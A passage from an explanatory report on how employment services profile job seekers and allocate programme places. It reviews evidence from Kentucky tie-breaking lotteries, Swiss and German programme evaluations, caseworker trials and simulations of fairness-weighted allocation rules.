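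Placement records alone can't show which group a course helped more. Suppose an agency finds that 55% of last year's participants with middling prospects are now in work, compared with 20% of those with poor prospects. If 50% of the first group and 8% of the second would have found work anyway, the course added five percentage points for the first group and twelve for the second. If 35% and 19% would have found work anyway, it added twenty points for the first group and one for the second.

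Allocating course places by lottery supplies the missing baselines. Winners and losers then have the same prospects on average, and are alike even in motivation and health problems that no database records. Any later difference between them that is too large to be luck must come from the course. Comparing the two groups at each level of the profiling score shows whether people with poor prospects gain less from the course.

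Detecting a difference in benefit between two groups takes a large experiment. Suppose support produces a five-point gain in one group and a twelve-point gain in the other. If 500 people in each group are offered support and 500 are not, the estimate of that seven-point difference has a margin of error of about 7.5 points, so an experiment on 2,000 people could easily miss it.

When places on a course are not assigned by lottery, researchers can match participants with people of the same age, schooling and work history who did not take part. This works only if the records include everything that affected both who got a place and who later found work. If advisers pick the most motivated clients and nobody records motivation, the course will look more effective than it is.

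### The American profiling law

In the early 1990s, the United States had rising long-term unemployment and little money for employment services. According to *Targeting Employment Services* (Eberts, O'Leary and Wandner, 2002), this led to interest in spending the money on people who would benefit most. In November 1993, Congress required every state to profile people claiming unemployment benefits. But states had to predict which claimants were likely to use up their benefits, rather than which would gain most from employment services.

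States exclude people who expect their old employer to take them back and those who find work through a union. Most states then use a statistical model to predict whether each remaining claimant will use up their unemployment benefits. Typical predictors are education, time in the last job, the local unemployment rate and job growth in the person's old industry and occupation. Civil rights law bars using age, race or sex as predictors. Each local office ranks its claimants from highest risk to lowest and refers them to job-search help in that order until places run out. People who refuse can lose their benefits.

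In the 2008 fiscal year, states profiled about 7.4 million claimants and referred 1.2 million of them to services, according to *Statistical Targeting to Support Reemployment Services*, a Labor Department webinar (O'Leary, Gibbons and colleagues, 2008). States also report how many of the people they refer find work within a year, but this placement rate has no comparison group. A department official who presented at the webinar said that states seemed to have no system for judging whether their help had worked.

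### Breaking ties in Kentucky

Kentucky broke ties for its last places at random, which created an experiment. The state scored each claimant from 1 to 20 by the share of available benefits the person was expected to use, with each point representing another 5%. Offices served claimants with the highest scores first. If an office had seven places left and ten claimants with the same score, it randomly chose which seven had to take part.

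*Is the Threat of Reemployment Services More Effective than the Services Themselves?* (Black, Smith and colleagues, 2002) studied 286 of these tied groups between October 1994 and June 1996. It compared 1,236 claimants who had to take part to keep their benefits with 745 who did not have to.

On average, the requirement reduced time on benefits by 2.2 weeks and benefit payments by $143, and raised earnings over the following year by $1,054. The first two figures are inconsistent, because claimants received about $168 a week, which makes $143 less than one week's benefit. Black and colleagues found that the records often left out the weeks of a second claim, which probably exaggerates the reduction in weeks on benefits. The earnings estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from about −$100 to $2,200.

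Much of the effect came before anyone had received help. About 13% of the claimants who had to take part stopped drawing benefits after the first two weeks, compared with 4% of the others. They received a letter about the requirement at around that time. By then, the gap between the two groups had reached three-quarters of its maximum. Some of the claimants who left returned soon afterwards, and the requirement raised the share of people with an interrupted claim by six percentage points. The earnings gain came mostly in the first six months and had disappeared by the end of the year.

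The help was light. Most people who attended the first session went on to job-search activities that took four to six hours, and only 14% got a referral to education or training. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the effect of a compulsory appointment on people who can find work quickly, but much weaker evidence about the wage subsidies and long courses that Austria planned to withhold from its low group.

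### Whether gains rose with the score

Black and colleagues also estimated the effects separately for claimants with different scores.

| Score | Share of benefits the model expected them to use | Weeks on benefits | Benefits received | Earnings in the following year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–13 | 25–65% | −2.2 | −$270 | +$940 |
| 14–15 | 65–75% | −1.9 | −$14 | −$1,257 |
| 16 | 75–80% | −3.1 | −$466 | +$4,176 |
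| 17–19 | 80–95% | −1.9 | +$182 | +$690 |

The effects don't grow as risk rises from the top of the table to the bottom, so ranking claimants by risk did not direct help to those who gained most from it. But the effects don't shrink steadily either, as they would if people with poor prospects gained little.

The large earnings gain at a score of 16 is questionable. It would mean that one extra point on the score changed the effect on earnings from a loss of about $1,300 to a gain of about $4,200. A statistical test rejects equal effects across the four groups for earnings, but not for weeks or benefits. Each group contains only 390 to 652 people. The lotteries also included nobody with a score of 20, the highest risk.

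Berger, Black and Smith (2001), in *Evaluating Profiling as a Means of Allocating Government Services*, similarly found that the risk of long-term unemployment was not highly correlated with the effects of programmes, as cited in *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009).

Another part of the Kentucky study gives some support to giving priority to people in the middle. Black and colleagues compared people at the same rank in the two groups, as the JTPA researchers had done, but ranked them by how long they drew benefits. The reduction in benefits was concentrated between the 25th and 75th percentiles, with very little effect on people who would otherwise have used up all or nearly all of their benefits.

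This may be partly because benefits stopped after 26 weeks. Someone who finds work after 40 weeks instead of 60 has gained a great deal but draws 26 weeks of benefits either way, so the comparison shows no effect. As with the JTPA ranks, an agency would not know in advance how long each person would draw benefits, and Kentucky's score predicted this only moderately well. People selected by score used 78% of their benefits on average, compared with 67% for people selected at random and 93% for a group selected with perfect foresight.

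Black and colleagues checked whether they could have reached the same results without the lotteries. An ordinary regression on all claimants estimated the earnings gain at $82 or about $350, depending on which characteristics it included, compared with $1,054 from the lotteries. Part of the gap may be real, because the regression included claimants whose scores were not tied. But the comparison is a reason to be cautious about studies without lotteries.

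### Swiss courses that did the least harm to hard cases

Newer studies without lotteries use much richer records and search more systematically for differences in gains. *Heterogeneous Employment Effects of Job Search Programmes* (Knaus, Lechner and Strittmatter, 2017) covers 85,198 people who registered as unemployed in Switzerland in 2003. About 13,000 of them took a job-search course, which typically lasted three weeks and taught skills such as writing a CV.

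A search like this can turn up false patterns. A researcher who runs 50 independent tests has a 92% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference even if none exists. Knaus and colleagues therefore used half of the sample to find which of 1,268 variables seemed to matter, and the other half to measure how much they mattered. They repeated this for 30 random splits and averaged the results.

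The courses reduced participants' employment by 0.8 months in the first six months and by 1.1 months over 31 months. By the last months of that period, the effect was close to zero.

People with weak prospects lost less by attending a course. In the first six months, the loss was about eight days smaller for unskilled workers than for others. Foreigners also lost less, perhaps because they had fewer personal contacts through whom to look for work. After the first six months, the effects differed little between people.

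The probable reason is what economists call a lock-in effect. Someone who would have found a job within two weeks loses paid work by spending three weeks in a classroom, but someone who would have been unemployed for a year loses very little.

Caseworkers nevertheless tended to choose people with better prospects, which Knaus and colleagues call "cream-skimming". The differences were small. Participants had worked for 83% of the previous two years, compared with 79% for the others. Only 674 people, or 0.9% of the sample, had a predicted gain from the course. Of these, 7% attended, compared with 16% of everyone else. Caseworkers had rated 43% of the 674 as having low employability, three times the share among the rest.

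These results contradict the idea that programmes do least for people with poor prospects, because the course set them back less than it did others. They are still not a reason to send those people on the course, since almost everyone in the sample would have done better without it. To decide who should take part, the agency needs to know whether the programme helps people at all, as well as who gains more than others.

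### German programmes for the long-term unemployed

The German evidence is more relevant to Austria's low group. *Active labor market policies for the long-term unemployed* (Goller, Lechner and colleagues, 2021) studied 302,626 unemployed people on means-tested benefits, most of whom had been out of work for a long time. About 49,000 of them started one of three kinds of programme in early 2010. The table shows how many extra days of work each kind of programme gave participants over the next three years.

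| Programme | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Training in job applications | +36 | +26 |
| Reducing obstacles to work, for example by teaching people about an occupation | +35 | +37 |
| Private placement service | +45 | +54 |
| *Days worked without any programme* | *181* | *138* |

Without help, the men would have worked about one day in six over the three years, and the women one day in eight. All three programmes helped them despite these poor prospects. For women, the placement service raised the time spent in work by almost two-fifths. The gains lasted until the end of the three years, unlike those in Kentucky.

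Goller and colleagues could not rely on random assignment, so they tested whether their comparison had missed some difference between participants and non-participants. They took people who had also been unemployed at the end of 2007 and looked at how much they worked in 2008, which a programme that started in 2010 cannot have affected. If future participants had already worked more that year than similar non-participants, the comparison must have missed a difference between the groups.

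For the three programmes in the table, the false "effect" was between one and two days, which could easily be chance. For a fourth programme, short placements inside firms, it was 15 days for men and nine for women. Employers helped choose the participants for those placements, and they probably noticed qualities that the records did not include. The researchers therefore dropped that programme from their main results. Passing this test makes a large hidden difference less likely for the other three programmes, but it doesn't prove that their estimates are right.

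The German training in job applications increased employment, while the similar Swiss course reduced it. Lock-in could explain the difference, since few German participants would otherwise have found a job during the weeks they spent on the programme. The two studies differ in country, year and economic conditions, so the contrast is only suggestive. But it agrees with Card, Kluve and Weber's review of earlier evaluations, which found larger effects on employment in studies of the long-term unemployed.

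The evidence on who gained most within the German sample is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Goller and colleagues write that people with worse work histories benefited more, and when they grouped people by predicted gain, those with good prospects were among those who gained least. But when they compared people directly by days worked in the previous five years, they found no clear pattern for either sex.

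Where people lived made a clearer difference, at least for women. They gained more from the application training and the placement service in western Germany than in the east. They also gained more from the placement service in districts with low unemployment, presumably because it needs vacancies to fill. There was no such pattern for men.

This matters for a score like AMAS, which combined personal disadvantages and a weak local labour market into one forecast. A woman with poor health in a prosperous town and a healthy woman in a depressed district could both get a low predicted chance of work. If the German pattern also holds in Austria, a placement service would help the first woman more than the second, but caseworkers could not tell this from the score alone.

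The estimates for individuals are too rough to settle such cases. They are averages for people with similar records, and their typical error was about as large as their variation from person to person. For women on the placement service, for example, predicted gains had a standard deviation of 27 days and an average standard error of 25. Much of the apparent variation could therefore be noise.

The studies also assume that helping one person doesn't take a job from someone else. If a placement service gets a client into a vacancy that another unemployed person would have filled, the client gains but total employment does not rise. Goller and colleagues argue that the programmes were too small for this to matter much, but an agency that offered them to everyone could not rely on that argument.

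### Caseworkers who ignored the predictions

German and Swiss caseworkers did not choose participants much better than chance. In Germany, their choices led to an average of 171 days of work over three years, the same as a random allocation of the same places would have achieved. A system that predicts gains could in principle help them. Dehejia (2005) argues in *Program evaluation as a decision problem* that assigning people individually can raise a programme's average effect.

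In 2005, Switzerland tried a system, built by Behncke and colleagues, that predicted how many months of stable work each job seeker would have in the next year under each kind of programme and with no programme. It drew on the records of 460,442 earlier job seekers. For one client, it might predict 6.7 months with no programme, 6.1 with a computer course and 2.7 with a job-search course. The system showed the best options in green and the worst in red, and updated the figures every two weeks.

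The trial took place in 21 employment offices. Within each office, a random draw gave about half of the regular caseworkers access to the predictions for their own clients. These caseworkers could still choose any programme. The researchers also calculated predictions for the other caseworkers' clients but did not show them to anyone, so that they could compare how often the two groups chose the recommended option.

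Caseworkers with access looked up the predictions for only 37% of their clients, and 15% of these caseworkers never looked at any. Caseworkers' choices matched the top recommendation for 12% of clients, both with and without access. Counting any of the recommended options as a match raised the figure to 29% in both groups. These figures exclude Geneva, where caseworkers hardly used the system.

Caseworkers looked up the predictions for only 37% of clients, so the average for the whole group would understate any effect of seeing them. For example, if looking had raised the share of matching choices from 12% to 22%, the group average would have risen only to about 16%. Behncke and colleagues formally adjusted for this and found no sign that seeing the predictions led caseworkers to follow them.

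The caseworkers' usual choices were very different from the recommendations, so they were not reaching the same conclusions on their own. The researchers suggest that the caseworkers trusted their own judgement more or saw the system as a threat to their independence. A similar Canadian system never went into use, partly because front-line staff feared for their jobs.

Some caseworkers may also have wanted something that the system did not predict. In a survey, about 40% of Swiss caseworkers said their main goal for low-skilled clients was to improve the clients' personal situation, compared with 25% who named a quick return to work, the goal that Swiss law prioritizes. A forecast of months in work is of limited use to a caseworker trying to help a client cope with debt or depression.

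Polish counsellors, by contrast, accepted nearly every result, but they had to record a reason to change one. Swiss caseworkers had to log in to see a suggestion and could ignore it without explanation. Staff in both countries may mostly have done what took the least effort.

The Swiss trial shows that giving caseworkers predictions is not enough to change their decisions. It can't show whether the predictions were right, because caseworkers did not follow them. Behncke and colleagues suggest paying staff to follow the recommendations during a pilot, which would allow a proper test.

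### Finding out about Austria's low group

The German results agree with the finding by Eppel and colleagues that Austria's low group did not generally gain less from programmes. Together, these findings undermine the case for reserving expensive programmes for the middle group.

The AMS's pilot could not show whether the outside counselling planned for group C would have been a good replacement. If counselling gave people 20 extra days of work and a wage subsidy gave them 60, both would be better than nothing, but each person switched from a subsidy to counselling would work 40 fewer days. Counselling could still be the better use of a fixed budget if the agency could counsel four people for the price of one subsidy.

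The AMS could have tested this with a version of the Kentucky design. It could have used a lottery to assign people whose long-term chance of work was close to the 25% cut-off to the rules for either group B or group C. The comparison would have shown how the change in rules affected people near the cut-off, but not how it affected those with almost no chance of finding work. In Kentucky, only 2.6% of the people required to take part were chosen by lottery, so most places still went to claimants by rank.

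A service that wants to learn about everyone can allocate all places by lottery but give people in greater need better odds. It might give people in great need a 90% chance of a place and others a 10% chance. Because anyone might or might not get a place, the analysis can correct for the unequal odds by giving more weight to people who had an unlikely result. Wilder and Welle (2024) found that well-designed schemes can often reach high-need people 90% as well as the best possible scheme. These schemes would need less than twice as many people as an ordinary randomised trial to measure a programme's average effect. Finding out whether the low group gains less than the middle group would take an even larger sample.

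A study's findings depend on the outcomes it measures as well as its design. The Kentucky, Swiss and German studies measured work, earnings or benefits, but not health, debt or isolation. A year in a social enterprise might improve the health of someone in group C and reduce their debt and isolation without leading to a regular job, and these studies would have recorded no gain.

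## Simulations of different objectives for allocating support

Researchers can simulate a different objective using the records of real job seekers. They estimate how much each programme helps different people, predict how each person would fare under each programme, and reassign the places under the new objective. The people and programmes stay the same, so any change in who gets help comes from the objective.

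### Giving more weight to people with poor prospects

*Inequality-Averse Outcome-Based Matching* (Körtner and Bach, 2026; first circulated in 2023) simulates reallocating programme places among 62,475 people from the 2003 Swiss records that Knaus and colleagues had studied. About 3,300 of them had taken a computer, language or vocational course, about 11,600 had taken a job-search course, and the rest had not been in a programme.

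For each person, they predicted the months in work that would follow each of the five options. Their method combines a model of outcomes with a model of whom caseworkers sent where. It works if either model is right but, like other comparisons without a lottery, it depends on complete records. They then looked for the allocation that makes this sum, taken over everyone, as large as possible:

m^(1−ε) / (1−ε)

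Here m is a person's predicted months in work under the option they get, and a higher ε (epsilon) gives more weight to an extra month for someone who would otherwise work little. At ε = 0, the formula adds up the months. At ε = 1, where the logarithm of m replaces the fraction, an extra month counts four times as much for someone expecting 5 months of work as for someone expecting 20.

Suppose one course place is left, and it would raise one man's expected time in work from 4 months to 7, or another's from 16 months to 20. At ε = 0 the second man gets the place, because he gains four months instead of three. At ε = 0.5 the first man gets it, because his gain scores 1.29 and the second man's scores 0.94. The allocation switches from the second man to the first at an ε of about 0.24.

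How much is lost by using such a weight depends on who gains from the programmes. The table gives the estimated effect of each programme, in months of work, for four equal-sized groups ranked by how much they would work without help.

| Programme | Worst prospects | Second group | Third group | Best prospects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocational training | +6.4 | +4.3 | +2.6 | −0.1 |
| Computer course | +5.2 | +4.0 | +3.4 | +1.1 |
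| Language course | +1.7 | +2.7 | +2.9 | +2.2 |
| Job-search course | +0.7 | −0.9 | −1.6 | −2.2 |

On these estimates, creaming would have been very wasteful. Giving the 858 vocational places to typical members of the group with the worst prospects would add about 5,500 months of work. Giving them to typical members of the group with the best prospects would reduce work by about 110 months, even though those trainees would have a higher placement rate.

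The next table shows the average gain, in months, from reallocating all the programmes. It includes people who get no place.

| ε | Worst prospects | Second group | Third group | Best prospects | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.91 | 1.02 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 2.27 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 2.48 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.85 |

Even with no extra weight (ε = 0), the quarter with the worst prospects received more than half of the total gain. Raising ε to 0.5 gave that group more and barely lowered the average gain. The other three groups lost about 1.2 months for every month it gained. When ε rose from 0.5 to 1, they lost about 1.7 months for every month it gained. Only 6% of all assignments changed between ε = 0 and ε = 1.

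The trade-off could be much worse under other assumptions about who benefits. Körtner and Bach replaced the real programmes with an invented one and varied who gained most from it. Raising ε from 0 to 1 reduced the average gain by 2% if the programme mostly helped people with poor prospects, 10.5% if gains were unrelated to prospects, and 23% if it mostly helped people with good prospects.

The 0.90-month figure is probably too high because Körtner and Bach used the same estimates to choose the allocation and to evaluate it. If the model overestimates someone's gain, that person is more likely to get a place, and the overestimate is then counted as part of the benefit. The comparison between values of ε is more reliable because this flaw affects the results for all of them.

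The 0.90-month gain is also relative to a service that offers no programmes. The estimates imply that assigning the actual places at random would have produced an average gain of about zero, because the harm from job-search courses would have cancelled the benefit of the other programmes. The simulated service could leave harmful places empty, which probably explains much of its success.

Better selection achieves less when the number of participants is fixed. When Knaus and colleagues kept the number of people on job-search courses the same and chose the best possible participants, the average loss in the first six months fell by 60%, from 0.82 months of work to 0.33, so the courses still reduced employment over that period.

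### Fair scores and the gender gap

Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution*, used the same Swiss records to ask whether making a risk score fair to women would narrow the gender gap in long-term unemployment. A year after a programme began or would have begun, 43.6% of the women and 39.7% of the men they studied were still unemployed, a gap of 3.9 percentage points.

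The simulation used a test sample of 32,148 people. It first estimated how each of six programmes would change each person's risk of long-term unemployment. It then calculated ordinary risk scores and two sets of "fair" ones. One set had to be unrelated to sex, and the other had to satisfy equal opportunity, which means correctly flagging the same share of the women and the men who would become long-term unemployed.

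The simulations used the scores to order people in a queue. A Flemish-style queue put the people at highest risk first. An Austrian-style queue put the middle 40% first and everyone else behind them in random order. People at the front then got either the best remaining programme for them or one drawn at random. The table shows results for when people got the best remaining programme.

| Places | Queue and score | Women | Men | Gap |
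|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | Highest risk first, ordinary score | 40.4% | 37.2% | 3.2 |
| Actual number | Highest risk first, equal opportunity | 40.9% | 36.8% | 4.1 |
| Five times as many | Highest risk first, ordinary score | 35.1% | 34.2% | 0.9 |
| Five times as many | Highest risk first, equal opportunity | 36.2% | 33.2% | 3.0 |
| Five times as many | Middle first, ordinary score | 35.3% | 34.1% | 1.2 |

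The fair scores left a wider gap because women actually were at higher risk. The ordinary scores reflected this and gave more women priority for the effective courses. The fairness rules made women's scores closer to men's, so men and women got roughly equal numbers of these places and similar benefits, and the original gap remained.

With the actual number of places, the choice of score changed the gap by less than one point, and both sexes did better than they had in reality. But the pattern was the same for both fairness rules, both queues and both ways of choosing a programme, and it became much stronger as the number of places grew.

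Zezulka and Genin also found no efficiency gain from putting the middle group first. With the actual number of places and ordinary scores, both queues led to a long-term unemployment rate of 38.6%. This is further evidence against Austria's plan, although the simulation left out the outside counselling that the AMS intended for its low group.

Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, applied a fairness rule to the allocation instead of the score. To show why an agency might want such a rule, they describe a hypothetical case in which women gain more from vocational training and men gain more from computer courses. A rule that only maximises employment would send every woman to vocational training and every man to computer courses.

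Their method adjusts the data so that they no longer reveal sensitive traits, derives a short set of yes-or-no rules, and translates those rules back into the original variables so staff can read them. On Swiss data, this reduced average employment chances only slightly. Some people gained and others lost, mostly among those with weak ties to the labour market. But equal access to programmes is a different aim from equal outcomes, and an agency that wants to close a gap in outcomes may have to give more places to the group that is behind.

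### How withheld help can make a forecast come true

*Performativity and Prospective Fairness* (Zezulka and Genin, 2023) explains why checking a score for fairness before using it is not enough. Suppose 60% of both the women and the men with a certain score stay unemployed. The employment service then sends them all on a course, which lowers the risk by 20 percentage points for women and 10 for men. Now 40% of the women and 50% of the men stay unemployed, so the score fails a fairness test it used to pass, because the course helped women more than men. The paper cites a proof by Mishler and Dalmasso that scores stop meeting two standard fairness measures in this way once they change decisions.

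Withholding help can make a forecast more accurate. Suppose people in a low group have a 10% chance of finding work without a wage subsidy and a 30% chance with one, and half of them have been getting it. In past records, 20% of the group will have found work, which is below Austria's 25% cut-off. If the agency then stops offering the subsidy to this group, only 10% will find work. The forecast that they will not find work will then be right for 90 people in 100, up from 80.

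A model retrained on the new records will predict 10%, which will make the case for refusing help look stronger. Nobody in those records will have received the subsidy, so the agency can no longer find out that it worked.

If the agency instead gives the subsidy to everyone in the low group, 30% find work. Once the model is retrained, the same people could score above the cut-off and lose the subsidy that raised their scores. Effective help also makes the original forecast look less accurate, which Junquera and Kern (2025), in *From rules to forests*, call a "blessed curse". To deal with this, they tested predictions only on people who had taken no programme, but those people may differ from the rest in other ways.

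The examples show how such a loop can arise but do not measure its strength in a real service. The simulation of the gender gap left the loop out by assuming that the same kinds of people would keep arriving at the employment service. Zezulka and Genin defend this assumption by arguing that far more people are in work than out of it, so the service has little effect on who becomes unemployed next. The argument is weaker for people who repeatedly return to the register, because their scores in a model like AMAS depend partly on their earlier unemployment spells and programmes.

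### Better predictions or more places

An agency that wants to reach the people at greatest risk can improve its forecasts or pay for more places. In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo compare these options by the share of the worst-off people whom the service reaches. In their mathematical model, that share depends on how many people count as worst off, how many people the service can reach, and R², the proportion of the variation in outcomes that the forecast explains. The model assumes that outcomes and forecasting errors both follow a bell curve.

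Suppose a service wants to reach the worst-off 20% of its clients, has room for 20% and has forecasts with an R² of 25%. Under the model's formula, the service would reach 43.6% of the worst-off group. Raising R² to 35% would increase this share to 49.1%, while making room for 30% of clients would increase it to 57.6%. The extra places add about two and a half times as much as the better forecasts, a figure called the prediction-access ratio. The service should therefore pay for the places unless they cost more than about two and a half times as much as the better forecasts.

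The paper proves that a small increase in capacity helps a service reach its target group at least as much as an equal percentage-point increase in R², provided that R² is between 15% and 85%, the target group makes up 3% to 50% of clients, and the service has no more places than there are people in that group. Better prediction helps more when R² is close to zero, because the service is then choosing almost at random. It can also help more when predictions are nearly perfect and the service has exactly enough places for the target group.

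Real forecasts are at the low end of this range. A model trained on German records of 553,980 unemployment spells had an R² of 15%. With places for a quarter of job seekers, it would have reached 56% of the 15% who stayed unemployed longest. Reaching three-quarters of this group would take places for about 40% of all job seekers. A decision tree with four levels of questions, which fits on one sheet of paper, reached 1% to 8% fewer of this group than the complex model.

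*On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* continues this work with newer German records and divides the available information into five groups: personal background, situation just before becoming unemployed, last job, employment history, and past dealings with the employment agency. Nearly all the improvement came from past dealings with the agency, which include earlier unemployment, benefits and programmes. In an illustrative case where adding each group of data costs as much as raising capacity by five percentage points, the best plan is to get the most useful data first and spend further money on capacity.

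Both papers count someone as helped once the service has reached them. They don't measure gains, so they can't show whether the extra places would get anyone into work. They also assume that extra places would be as good as existing ones, which may not be true if the service has to hire inexperienced counsellors.

### Whether simple rules do as well

The four-level tree suggests that a simple rule can come close to a complex model, but an agency's existing rules may be much worse. Junquera and Kern tested the rules of the Catalan employment service, which scores job seekers' employability from 0 to 139 and puts them into groups linked to particular kinds of help. Officials chose the score's weights by intuition. Caseworkers changed the assigned group in 20% of cases, far more often than in Poland.

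The researchers trained four statistical models on records from 2017 to 2020 and compared them with the rules on 11,082 unemployment spells in 2022. The machine-learning models were better than the rules at separating people who became long-term unemployed from those who did not, and the risks they predicted were much closer to what happened. The most complex models were only modestly better than ordinary regression.

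The comparison reflects more than the difference between rules and statistics, because the Catalan rules did not use earlier spells of unemployment, the kind of information that proved most useful in Germany. A short rule based on past unemployment might have done much better. The service had also not designed the rules to predict long-term unemployment, so the researchers had to decide which scores and groups to count as high risk.

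Statistical models also predict better than caseworkers in the studies that Junquera and Kern cite, but all these comparisons concern jobseekers' baseline chances of finding work. In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2024), Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan question the legitimacy of decision-making algorithms that optimise predictive accuracy, and making a model more accurate would not resolve their objection.

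### Choices for the designer and what they cost

An agency can name its objective before building a model, so that it knows which data are worth paying for. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* also simulates cash transfers in Ethiopia under different objectives. If the aim is to reach as many poor households as possible, a growing budget should go to surveys and transfers together. Much of the initial budget should instead go to surveys if the aim gives more weight to the poorest, using the same kind of formula as Körtner and Bach. Naming a precise objective has a political drawback, because people who disagree about what a service is for can often agree on a vague aim, and a precise one may break up their coalition.

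Estimating gains separately from baseline chances lets agencies choose the right programme as well as the right person. In the Swiss simulation, the choice between a Flemish-style and an Austrian-style queue hardly changed the overall rate of long-term unemployment. Giving each person the best remaining programme instead of a random one reduced the rate by about 1.5 percentage points, or 3.7 points with five times as many places. These best-case figures assume that the estimates are right and that staff follow them. Estimating individual gains requires detailed records, and the estimates are often very uncertain, as the German study of long-term unemployed people showed.

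If an agency publishes the weight it gives to need, ministers and the public can debate it without having to find it in the code. But a weight applied to individuals can look like favouritism towards a group. In Körtner and Bach's simulation, raising ε from 0 to 1 increased the average gain of foreigners whose native language was not German, French or Italian from 1.09 months to 1.47, while everyone else's fell from 0.84 to 0.64, even though the formula had no term for citizenship or language. The formula also defines need as poor job prospects, so it would not help a bookkeeper who has fled a violent partner but will soon find work.

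Giving more weight to people with poor prospects doesn't guarantee them places. When Körtner and Bach's invented programme mostly helped people with good prospects, an ε of 0.25 still gave no places to the group with the worst prospects. Reserving places for people with poor prospects guarantees them some, and staff can understand the rule without a formula. The effect on total time in work depends on the programme. By the Swiss estimates, moving a language-course place from a typical member of the third group to a typical member of the group with the worst prospects would lose about 1.2 months of work, while moving a vocational place between the same groups would gain 3.8. However, staff with a placement target can fill the reserved places with the qualifying people who are easiest to place in work.

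Zezulka and Genin recommend allocating some places at random so that the agency can later evaluate its own rule. Their method can simulate giving someone a programme only if similar people have received it before. If a strict rule refuses a whole group, the agency loses the evidence it needs to reconsider that rule, and a few random places would preserve this evidence. Someone with a strong claim may lose a place by chance, although a lottery can give people in greater need better odds.

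The Swiss records used the same code for people whom caseworkers had given no programme and people who had found work before anyone made a decision. To avoid making "no programme" look too effective, Zezulka and Genin had to assign hypothetical start dates to people without a programme and drop 5,076 who were already in work by those dates. A useful record of refusals would show who was eligible, what the rule recommended, what the adviser decided and why. Keeping such records takes up advisers' time and creates another store of sensitive data, which needs a legal basis. Advisers may also write whatever reason is easiest to defend.

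### What the simulations leave out

None of these studies simulates an office judged by the placement rate of the people it serves. Even with no aversion to inequality (ε = 0), Körtner and Bach's objective counts employment among everyone on the register, including people who get no programme place, so it rewards additional employment, not the number of participants who find jobs. The simulations can estimate what a ministry gives up by choosing one objective over another, but not how much creaming a placement target would add.

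The simulations also depend on assumptions about what staff will do. Zezulka and Genin treat the best possible choice of programme and a random choice as the upper and lower limits of what advisers might achieve. An adviser trying to maximise placements could do worse than random, for example by giving vocational training to the people with the best prospects. Swiss caseworkers ignored predicted gains and Polish counsellors accepted nearly every profile, so the same formula could have very different effects in the two countries.

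Private providers can undo an allocation. A need-weighted formula might send a labourer with a bad back to a contractor, but a contractor paid only when participants find jobs may still "park" him, meaning it gives him little help. The simulations assume that he gets the same help as past participants.

Zezulka and Genin call their own approach rather paternalistic because it ignores what unemployed people want. Job seekers who don't want the course a formula picks may attend without trying, or give different answers the next time they are profiled. Expanding a programme fivefold could also reduce its effect if its graduates displace other job seekers.

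A simulation keeps its objective and budget fixed, but governments often revise their plans, as Austria's and Poland's labour ministries did. Publishing ε would make such a change easier to notice but would not prevent it.
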